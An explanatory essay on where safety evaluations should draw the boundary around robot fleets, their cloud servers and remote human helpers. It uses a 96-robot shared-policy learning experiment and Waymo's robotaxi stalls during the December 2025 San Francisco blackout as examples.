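# Should safety evaluations treat a robot fleet and its cloud controller as one agent?

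## Robot fleets, their central computers and the choice of what to evaluate

A robot fleet is a group of robots or driverless vehicles run by one organisation and linked by shared software, servers or staff. For example, a robotaxi stops at a building site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software sends a request over the mobile network for help identifying the closed lane. A person hundreds of miles away looks at the camera feeds, marks the lane and turns to the next request, and the car drives off. Suppose engineers then use recordings of this and similar stops to change the driving software. The following week, every car in the fleet treats such cones differently, including cars that have never been near the site.

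The question about the cones is an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which explains how the robotaxi company's staff help its cars. Some of those staff work 8,500 miles away in the Philippines, Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

To judge whether such a car is safe, evaluators must first decide what counts as the car. Its braking distance depends on the machine on the road, but its behaviour at the cones also depends on a person, a network and a software release that may be a week old. The evaluation boundary is the line between what evaluators test and what they take as given. Much safety certification draws that line around one machine or one design, which leaves out the fleet's cloud controller, meaning the central computers and services that run, direct, assist or update the robots. Cloud controllers vary widely in how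 much control they have over the robots.

### Four links between a robot and a centre

Fleets use different mixes of four links: a shared policy, over-the-air updates, cloud inference or dispatch, and remote human help. These links differ most in what a robot can still do when one is cut.

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. In a fleet with a shared policy, many robots run copies of one such program or receive its output from a server. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries. Pooled data from their attempts and from human supervisors' corrections was used to improve a single policy, which went back out to the fleet and reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies the same idea to 96 robots. A robot with its own copy of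 the policy keeps working when the network fails, though it stops learning from the others. It also keeps any flaws in that copy, as does every other robot in the fleet. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event makes many units fail together, and a flaw in a shared policy can cause one even if every robot is offline.

An over-the-air update is new software that reaches a robot through a network after its sale or deployment. A robot that loses its connection keeps running the last version it received. It misses both repairs and new mistakes, and the fleet gradually splits into machines that run different versions. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this drift among the risks of cloud-connected control, along with unsafe model updates and stolen credentials. Even if updates are rare, a single one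 can replace all the software a tester has examined.

Cloud inference makes the dependence continuous. The policy runs on remote servers, which send actions back to the robot, because a large model needs more computing power than many robots can carry. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) ran ten robot arms from one remote graphics processor. Each reply from the server contained a "chunk", a short run of future movements, so an arm could work through one chunk while the server computed the next. The arms made thirty movements a second. An arm sorting bricks into bins used up to twenty movements from a chunk, so it could run for at most about two-thirds of a second before needing the next one. An arm picking bricks off a turning table used up to ten, because older instructions no longer fitted the scene. If the next chunk came late,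 the arm ran out of movements and paused, which the researchers call starvation.

In the same experiment, when half of the arms had the turntable job, a schedule that strongly favoured those arms raised their output and lowered that of the arms sorting into bins. How well one arm worked therefore depended partly on what the other nine were doing, which a test of a single arm with the server to itself would not have shown.

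Cloud robots differ in how much they lose in an outage. In *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot can take its actions from a remote server or from its own laptop, and the control of its body stays on board in both cases. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics splits the policy, with the larger part in the cloud and a decoder on the robot. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, trained a split policy to cope with delayed messages from the cloud by combining them with the robot's current camera view. They tested it in a small trial on a real arm, with ten attempts per condition. With one second of added network delay, their system succeeded in 80% of attempts with still objects and 70% with moving ones, while the rival method failed every time.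 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is a policy for robots that must work without a connection.

Dispatch is a looser form of central direction, in which a central computer decides where a robot goes and leaves the movement to the robot. *DeepFleet* (2025) concerns warehouse fleets in which a central coordinator issues the transport tasks and the interaction of hundreds of robots produces congestion, deadlocks and waves of traffic. A tester could not find these deadlocks by examining one robot alone. In Ocado's grocery warehouses, each robot needs clearance before it moves to a new location, which prevents collisions even when one machine breaks down, according to *Hives of activity* in the engineering magazine Ingenia. A robot cut off from such a system could presumably still brake and hold its load, but it would receive no new jobs or clearance to move.

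The link in the opening picture connects the vehicles to human help. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The companies say their vehicles can manage without an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote to US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to him that its cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over. Outsiders cannot tell how often a cut link would make a car park before finishing its trip. Markey's staff questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often its vehicles get human help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

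### Advice, remote driving and the safe stop

A broken connection can have very different effects depending on whether a distant person is advising a vehicle or driving it. The usual reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines the terms of driving automation. Its key term is the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to whatever is on the road. In J3016, remote assistance means that a person elsewhere provides "information or advice" so that a trip can continue when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all of" the driving task by a remote driver.

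SAE (2021) used a passing manoeuvre to illustrate the difference between remote driving and remote assistance. If a person performs the manoeuvre from a distance, they are driving remotely, and the vehicle counts as Level 3, which requires a human ready to take over. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself, they are assisting, and the vehicle counts as Level 4, which does not.

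Direct control is commonly called teleoperation, but J3016 avoids the term because the literature uses it inconsistently. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, found the same tasks under different names and different tasks under the same name. Standards bodies also divide the field differently. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for slow automated shuttles and delivery vehicles, puts both advice and temporary driving under "remote support". In what follows, teleoperation means that a person elsewhere directly controls the machine's movements, and remote assistance means that the machine keeps that control.

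Some real robotaxi services are hard to classify as either remote advice or remote driving. Tesla's letter to Markey says that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a robotaxi that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo calls its ordinary service advice, which the car's software can reject. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that the company does have remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. Much of this dispute is about what counts as driving. The assistants do not hold the wheel, but they do sometimes drive if driving includes deciding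 what the car should do when its own software is unsure.

When a trip cannot go on, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, treats remote assistance as an addition to this ability. The vehicle can stop by itself, and the human helps it continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, identify a gap in this approach. Suppose a car requests help at a construction site because the site lies outside the conditions its designers planned for. A person guides it in, and the connection fails halfway through. The person can no longer control the car, and nobody has established that the car's own system can stop it safely there. Braking hard in a straight line may not be safe, since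 in earlier simulations some of the same researchers judged it unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle close behind. Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the link.

The companies' assurances resolve this point only if their cars can pull over in the places where they needed help, which a tester could check. The definition in J3016 also concerns one vehicle on one trip, so it doesn't limit how many other cars may be stopped on the same street.

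### What certification examines

Per-unit certification is approval based on examining one machine or, far more often, one design. In a typical type approval, the manufacturer submits documents and a sample, a laboratory or authority tests the sample, and the approval covers every copy, provided the factory keeps making the same thing. The car a customer buys, for example, has not itself been crash-tested. The reasoning is that the copies do not differ in any way that matters, so a result for one holds for the others.

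Approving a design by testing a sample suits software fairly well in one respect, since two copies of a program are more alike than two castings of a brake disc. It suits connected fleets less well, because an update can change the design after approval and a server can supply behaviour that the tested sample does not contain. Because the robots run the same software, a tester can generalise from one to a thousand, but a single flaw can also appear in all thousand at once.

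System-level evaluation examines the robots together with the servers, staff, networks and update process they depend on. Ali and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot judge a robot only by how accurately it moves if cloud services update its policies, maps or fallback decisions. They ask for evidence including records of delays, tests of the local fallback and proof of sound security. Gathering this evidence is harder than testing a sample of robots because the servers belong to the operator or its suppliers and staffing changes from shift to shift. A good result for one operator may also be weak evidence about another that uses the same robots.

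The law mixes the two approaches. According to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), the European Union's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles also contains safety requirements for remote intervention. France has separate rules for authorising the people who intervene remotely.

Either kind of evaluation can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that a car which loses contact pulls over without endangering others, supported by track tests. Another might be that the service can survive the loss of a whole assistance centre, which track tests can't show. Waymo says in its letter that work moves automatically to another centre, and an evaluator would want to see that happen on a busy day.

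### Four places to draw the line

What a safety evaluation can detect depends on where it draws the boundary of the system, as an incident described in *Remote Back Seat Operators* shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

If the evaluation covers only **the single robot**, the assistant's answer is an input, like rain on a sensor. A tester can give the car a wrong answer on a closed road and see whether it stops. Such tests are repeatable and also catch worn parts and badly fitted sensors, but they don't measure how often wrong answers arrive.

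If evaluators draw the boundary around **the software version**, it includes every car that runs the same release. They then measure how often that release acts on bad advice across thousands of simulated or recorded scenes. Waymo says in its letter that it checks in every release cycle that the software refuses unsafe path suggestions. Evidence accumulates quickly because every car contributes to it, but some of it may no longer apply after the next release.

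**The fleet with its servers and staff** includes the assistant, so what the screen showed, how old the picture was and how many other requests were waiting all matter. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. In 2025 the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited part of this larger system. It spent several days at an assistance centre observing training and daily work, and compared Waymo's practice with the AVSC guidance.

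The widest boundary, around **the operating company**, adds decisions about whom to hire, how many people to put on a shift, when to release software and when to suspend the service. Markey's office was asking about the company when it objected that Waymo's overseas assistants, about half of the total, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Even this boundary is unclear, because Waymo supervises those assistants through outside vendors.

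These boundaries only partly overlap. A fleet may run several software versions during an update, and several companies' fleets may run the same version. An evaluator who assesses the fleet rather than the software therefore includes the staff and servers but may miss the same software running elsewhere.

### One agent or one system

Whether a robot fleet is one agent and whether evaluators should treat it as one system are separate questions, though easily confused. An agent is roughly a system whose behaviour is well explained by the goals it pursues and the information it acts on, though definitions differ. Whether to evaluate the fleet as one system depends on where faults begin and how far they spread.

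Whether a fleet is one agent doesn't settle whether to evaluate it as a whole. Engineers assess a railway's trains, signals and control rooms together without treating the railway as an agent. A human driver is clearly one agent, but licensing authorities test eyesight separately from driving. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) models a robot fleet as a federation of separate agents and explicitly rejects the idea of a "global super-agent" that absorbs them. But the robots in its model share a layer for coordination, fleet-wide policies, fault recovery and human oversight, and a fault in that layer could reach every robot. A reader could therefore accept that the fleet is a federation and still want a single evaluation of the whole, or could regard it as one agent and still want each robot's brakes tested separately.

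Deciding whether a fleet is one agent requires different evidence from deciding what to evaluate. To judge agency, an observer would check whether assigning goals to the whole fleet predicts its behaviour better than assigning goals to each robot. To choose what to evaluate, a tester can cut a link, load a faulty update or send a wrong answer, and count how many robots change what they do.

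## Ninety-six robots learning one shared policy, October 2026

In October 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI published an experiment in which one robot's failure changed how other robots moved. Their paper, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, covers five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing a stool together, and packing a phone and its accessories into the phone's box. Each task had its own shared policy. The largest fleets had 16 robots for each of the first three tasks, 32 for the stool and 96 for the phone box. All the robots were two-armed AgiBot G2s at a single site.

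*百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？* (孙, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a Xinhua news agency feature, calls the work a prototype validation, but the robot itself is a commercial product. AgiBot's 15,000th robot, a G2, went to a factory in June 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). The robots AgiBot has sold do not necessarily learn this way, but a company that ran the same loop on its commercial robots could change thousands of them at once.

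### How one robot's failure reaches the others

The researchers first trained a general-purpose robot policy called π0 on human demonstrations of each task, then ran it on several robots while operators watched and took over the controls when it went wrong. Training on those corrections raised the average success rate across the five tasks from 36% to 81%. After that, people gave the policy no more movements to copy.

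In the loop that followed, each robot attempted its task alone. When the attempt ended, an operator marked it as a success or a failure and reset the table. Successes went into a shared store, and the policy learned to imitate the actions recorded there. Failures stayed out because the policy would have learned their mistakes. The software used them to search for similar moments in successful attempts, including those of other robots.

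Each search starts from a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the recorded end of the failed attempt. It usually shows the approach to the mistake and leaves out the aftermath. The software turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It then compares the clip with every successful recording in the store and looks for the stretch that resembles it most. The cost of a match is the average distance between paired frames:

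$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert f_i - s_{p(i)}\rVert$$

Here $M$ is the number of frames in the failed clip, $f_i$ describes its $i$-th frame, and $s_{p(i)}$ describes the frame of the successful recording paired with it. Each one-frame step through the failed clip moves the successful recording forward by one or two frames, so a success can match even if the robot took up to twice as long over the same movement. The software finds the stretch of each successful recording that best matches the failed clip, keeps the ten closest matches, and adds a second before and after each one. In one example from the phone-box task, the lid topples as the left arm keeps adjusting its angle, and the search returns clips of attempts in which the lid went on properly.

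Training then uses those stretches more often. Every one-second piece of a successful recording has a weight $w$, and the chance that training selects it is proportional to that weight. After each search the weight changes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + v$$

$v$ is the share of the piece, from 0 to 1, that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new piece starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the next failure matches all of it and falls to 0.44 if the failure matches none of it. Training therefore picks a fully matched piece more than three times as often as an unmatched one. Every 500 training steps, the robots start using the updated policy, and their next attempts supply new successes and failures.

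A robot that has never dropped a lid can therefore start to handle lids differently because another robot dropped one. Someone who examined only the first robot would not find the cause, which lies in other robots' recordings and in weights on a server. A single failure has little effect because it raises the weight of only ten short stretches among the whole fleet's recordings, and the extra weight halves after five or six further searches unless they match the same stretches. Frequent failures shape the policy much more than rare ones.

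Operators' mistakes could spread by the same route. If an operator marked an attempt as a success when the robot had crushed the box, the crushing movements would enter the store and every robot on that task would train on them. An evaluation of such a fleet would therefore need to cover how operators label attempts as well as how the robots move.

The settings on the training servers also affect every robot. With 16 robots on the phone-box task, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, and the full method raised this to 86.7%. Success fell to 64.2% when the researchers switched off the search and sampled all successes equally, to 57.5% when they left out the extra second on either side of each match, and to 75.0% when they sent out a new version every 100 training steps instead of every 500. Each change left the policy worse than before the robots began practising, although the robots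 were the same. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, one sufficiently small training step on equally sampled successes improves the policy, but equal sampling made it worse over a full run with recordings from older versions in the store.

### Shared servers and mixed versions

In this experiment, the policy ran on six cloud servers, which also trained it, rather than on the G2s themselves. The robots sent their camera images and joint positions to the servers over a single link. Each reply contained 30 movements, enough for about one second. The servers pooled the requests, so no robot depended on a particular server. A server began computing when it had a full batch of requests or when the oldest had waited too long, so a paused robot did not hold up the rest. Most replies took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the computation, and fewer than 1% took more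 than a second.

Training ran at the same time, using each complete, labelled attempt as it arrived, about one every four minutes from each robot, without waiting for the slowest robot. The researchers replayed one day's timings and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot.

Because acting and training run at different speeds, two robots may be following different versions of the policy at once. Each reply in this system is labeled with the version that produced it. Since any server can answer any robot, a robot could presumably also switch versions from one second to the next within a single attempt. The 16 robots in *Learning while Deploying* avoid switching mid-attempt by running their own copies and loading a new version only between attempts. They loaded each new version a median of 38 seconds after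 the server published it. That fleet still runs mixed versions for a while after each update, because a robot halfway through making tea finishes with the old one.

A test result for such a fleet means little without a version number. After an accident, an investigator would also need to know which version had moved the arm. The labels on the replies could show which one, if the operator kept them.

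Restarting a robot's software creates a hazard that a test of the robot or the server alone could miss. Suppose the program controlling an arm crashes just after sending camera images to the servers. By the time a new program takes over, an operator may have moved a box, but the servers' reply to the old images may still be on its way. If the new program followed that reply, the arm would move as if the box were still in its old place, and no error would appear. To prevent this, the researchers gave each program its own ID and attached it to every request and reply, so a new program discards any reply meant for the one it replaced.

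The fleet used this local restart often. During the main 96-robot run, from 10:37 to 18:30 on one day, the researchers recorded 30 incidents on 22 robots. They grouped incidents that began close together and counted 19 fault events, or one every 22 minutes on average. Robot 20, for example, lost contact with a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was collecting data again at 11:37, while the other robots kept working. The researchers could compare the fleet's output in the ten minutes before and after 14 of the events, and it never fell below 88% of its earlier level.

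Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, not counting the pauses while people reset the tables. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any one time.

The calculation also leaves out failures of the shared servers and the link to them, which could stop every robot at once. The day's records include a small common-cause failure: exhausted computer memory stopped robots 44 to 47 within two minutes of each other, and they did not return before the run ended. A five-minute break in the link would be much worse, losing eight robot-hours across the fleet of 96, nearly as much as the 8.3 robot-hours lost to all 30 incidents that day. The researchers project that a fleet of 1,024 robots would also lose only 1.3% of its time to faults, but their projection leaves out the same shared failures. It supports using local restarts to fix local faults, but does not estimate how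 often the whole fleet would stop.

### Results by fleet size

The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. Two machines of one model are a small sample of a fleet. With the largest fleets, success ranged from 93.3% on the stool to 99.2% on the flowers. The phone-box policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The table gives the success rate in per cent for every fleet size in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, with a dash for results the researchers did not report.

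| Task | Starting policy | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Phone charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone box | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

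On all five tasks, the smallest fleet's policy performed worse after training than before. For the flowers and the T-shirt, the drop was only two or three attempts in 120, which chance could explain. But on the phone box, training with four robots cut the number of successes from 95 to 61. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match their failures. Learning during deployment can therefore make a whole fleet worse. The schedule in this experiment would not have prevented that, because new versions went out after a fixed number of training steps without having to pass a test.

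At the other end of the table, going from 64 robots to 96 added four successes in 120 attempts, which is also within the range of chance. The improvement from 16 robots to 96 is much clearer, but it could come from the number of robots or from the amount of data. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleet produced about six times as much data. Sixteen robots practising for six times as long might have done as well.

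Adding robots improved results less reliably when people supplied the corrections. On the stool task, the earlier stage of training with human takeovers reached 80.0% with eight robots and 63.3% with 16. The researchers think the operators may have had too many robots to watch, though the data also changed in other ways. For comparison, six people operating the robots by remote control completed the phone-box task in 75% of attempts, with individual scores from 25% to 95%.

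The 96 robots shared a policy but succeeded at different rates. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. The cause could be differences in the machines, their surroundings or the policy versions they used. Whatever the cause, the fleet's average would be a poor guide to robot 6's performance, so an evaluator would still have reason to test individual machines.

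All of these numbers measure task success, not harm. The scoring rules count some rough handling as failure, such as knocking over the vase or poking the table during the stool task, but they don't measure how hard an arm strikes something or how close it comes to a person. Operators also monitored safety during the main run, so the results don't show how the robots would behave unsupervised. A policy could learn a faster way to pack a phone that would endanger someone standing nearby, and operators who labelled only the finished box would mark it as a success.

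The search for similar moments does not distinguish minor failures from serious ones either. If one robot dropped a cable and another hit an operator, each would count as one failed attempt. Dropped cables are presumably far more common, so they would influence the policy far more. A company that used this method outside a laboratory would need a separate way to respond to rare, serious events, for example by stopping the fleet until engineers had examined the cause.

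### Earlier and parallel systems

Robots have pooled their experience for at least a decade. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google (2016) trained one network on more than 800,000 grasps made over two months by between 6 and 14 robot arms. The arms started with the same hardware settings, but their grippers wore unevenly, which helped the network cope with differences between machines. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 100 simulated robots and four real arms to study how a few people should divide their attention among many learning robots. They define a fleet as independent robots running the same policy, unlike a swarm, whose members must coordinate. They also show that the robots' separate decision problems can be combined into one by listing all the robots' states and actions together.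 In the combined problem, each robot's next state still depends only on its own state and action, so the robots are linked through the shared policy and the people who help them.

AgiBot's experiments grew from ten robots to 96 during 2026. *SOP* (2026), published in January, used ten robots that sent their attempts and human corrections to a cloud server and received new versions of the shared policy between attempts. In a grocery-restocking test, increasing the number of robots from one to four cut the time needed to reach 80% success from 174 minutes to 72. The 16-robot work followed in May and the 96-robot experiment in the autumn. According to The Robot Report, AgiBot and the manufacturer Longcheer plan to extend real-world reinforcement learning to more areas of precision manufacturing, including consumer electronics and car components.

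In its account of *SOP*, AGIBOT says that success and speed both fell when fleets moved to unfamiliar surroundings, then recovered after a few hours of training. The company presents this as evidence that robots can adapt on the job. For a safety evaluator, the hours before the recovery matter more, because the robots are working in a new place with a policy that does not yet suit it, and a test at the end of the day would miss that period.

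Other developers are also reducing the human share of the work. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a policy that learns from its own attempts, human corrections and feedback on success. The method more than doubled the amount of work completed on some of the harder tasks, though people still had to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. The 96-robot researchers tried a version of this method on the phone box and got 75.0%, below their starting policy. They ran only one round of improvement, while the original method uses several, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the full method would perform.

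NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* goes further by automating the resets and the checks. AI coding agents propose changes to the training method and test them on real robots. NVIDIA reports a 99% success rate on "pass@8", which normally counts a task as done if any of eight attempts works. A policy that succeeded in only 44% of independent attempts would reach 99% on that measure, so the figure is not comparable with the 98.3% for the phone box. A flaw in an automatic check could repeat the same misjudgement on every robot that uses it, whereas an operator who misjudges an attempt in the 96-robot experiment adds one bad recording to the store.

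## Waymo's remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis depend on a shared group of remote human helpers, as well as the kind of shared servers that AgiBot's robots depended on. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of the cars to request human help within the same hour. Cars stopped at dark traffic signals and waited for help, which came late. Waymo suspended its service that evening, and the company and the city have since disagreed about what regulators should do.

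### From the substation fire to the suspension

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in San Francisco. Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the next few hours.

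The cars' software treats a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week. But sometimes a car sent a "confirmation check", asking a remote helper to verify that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. A car that sent one stayed where it was until a helper dealt with the request, which normally happened quickly.

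At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for remote help rose far above their usual level, and the answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and told its cars to park or return to their depots. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles. He said he called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that Waymo complied (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

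Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Some later accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars, reporting more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

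Suspending rides did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The agency found 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

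Three Waymos got in the way of the fire department. One blocked an ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma and 7th Streets. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine or other unit heading to an active fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

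Waymo's explanation fits the remaining case less well. Firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was in their way, more than two hours before the surge in requests. A backlog of confirmation checks can therefore explain much of the evening's trouble, but probably not all of it.

### How a pool of helpers runs out

Waymo's helpers share requests from all the cars instead of each watching a set, and anyone in the pool with the right training can take the next one. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper needs to look at the scene. On an ordinary day, a few people can serve thousands of cars because most cars need no help at any given moment.

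Sharing helpers works as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout every car in the area meets dark signals at once. Suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds (these numbers are invented, not Waymo's). Each helper can answer 120 requests an hour, so all 20 can answer 2,400. If each car sends one request an hour, the helpers are idle two-thirds of the time. If each car sends ten, 8,000 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 5,600 an hour.

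It cannot grow that fast for long if a waiting car sends no further requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving send only as many requests as the helpers can answer. If $W$ is the number of cars stopped for help:

$$10\,(800 - W) = 2400, \qquad W = 560$$

In this invented fleet, 560 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment. The helpers answer 40 requests a minute, so each car waits about 14 minutes. More than 500 cars would be stuck within 15 minutes of the surge. The table shows the same fleet at four request rates, ignoring random bunching.

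| Requests per car per hour | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 | half a minute |
| 2 | about 13 | half a minute |
| 4 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 560 | 14 minutes |

When requests rise from two to four an hour per car, the service goes from working normally to having a quarter of its cars stuck. The tipping point is three. An operator watching average waiting times would get little warning, because waits barely change until the helpers are almost fully occupied. At the highest rate, ten requests an hour per car, doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 320 cars stopped, for four minutes each. Clearing the queue would take about 67 people, but the original 20 could clear it if each car made only two requests an hour.

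The 70 or so remote helpers Waymo had on duty in February 2026 served every city where it operates, and they included the specialists who deal with collisions and the police. A surge of requests in San Francisco could in principle slow answers to a car in another state. Requests from a crowded junction without working signals may also take longer to answer than average. Cars stopped in the road make traffic worse, which can leave other cars stuck and in need of help.

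The car's rule made sense for one car, because waiting a few seconds for an answer does little harm, while driving into a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone. But the rule relied on prompt answers, which no car could guarantee because the delay depended on how many other cars were waiting. The service could therefore fail even if every car followed its design. It is less certain that every car did. Fortune described videos in which some Waymos stopped in the middle of the junction and other drivers had to swerve around them, which is hard to reconcile with treating the junction as a four-way stop.

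Waymo's general description of its system would not have prepared an evaluator for this. In its letter to Markey, the company says that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before a helper answers. In its filing about the blackout, it says that the cars wait until a helper has dealt with the request. Both can be true if confirmation checks at dark signals were unusual requests. In that case, the cars depended most on helpers when the most cars needed them.

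Network problems may also have contributed to the delays. Soon after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson wrote that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, LightSource reported. In its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the volume of requests and didn't mention connectivity. Adding helpers can shorten a queue of requests but doesn't help a car that has lost its signal. Waymo's cars are meant to pull over if they lose contact, but a car that is still connected and waiting for a late answer may never trigger that fallback.

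### The emergency line and the other queues

The confirmation checks were one of several demands on Waymo's staff that evening. Police and fire crews can call a special hotline when a Waymo is in their way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

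The blackout had already strained the dispatchers, who received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. The fire department's calls rose by 58%, partly because people were trapped in elevators. So the power cut increased demand for emergency crews, Waymo's helpers and its hotline at the same time, and the dispatchers then lost time because Waymo had too few helpers. A company that planned for a surge in each service separately would still have underestimated the effect of demand rising for all of them at once.

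When neither the car nor a helper could solve the problem, someone had to go and move the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews had moved two. City records show at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a Waymo car, and SFMTA thinks the true number is higher because crews had more urgent work than filling in reports.

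During an earlier emergency in the city, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The city says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### What officials have learned

At a Commission conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo's representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to give a count of stalls or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo released the figures for cars and stops, but it has not disclosed how long the stops lasted or where they happened. The city wants that information for its emergency planning.

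City supervisors again sought answers from Waymo at a hearing on March 2. Waymo's representatives apologized and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people they had added. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage.

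The published numbers support Jain on delay. Using a helper abroad adds about a tenth of a second to each message, while the stops that the Commission counted lasted at least two minutes. Replacing every overseas helper with an American one would not have shortened the queue. Distance could still matter in other ways, for example if overseas staff know less about local conditions.

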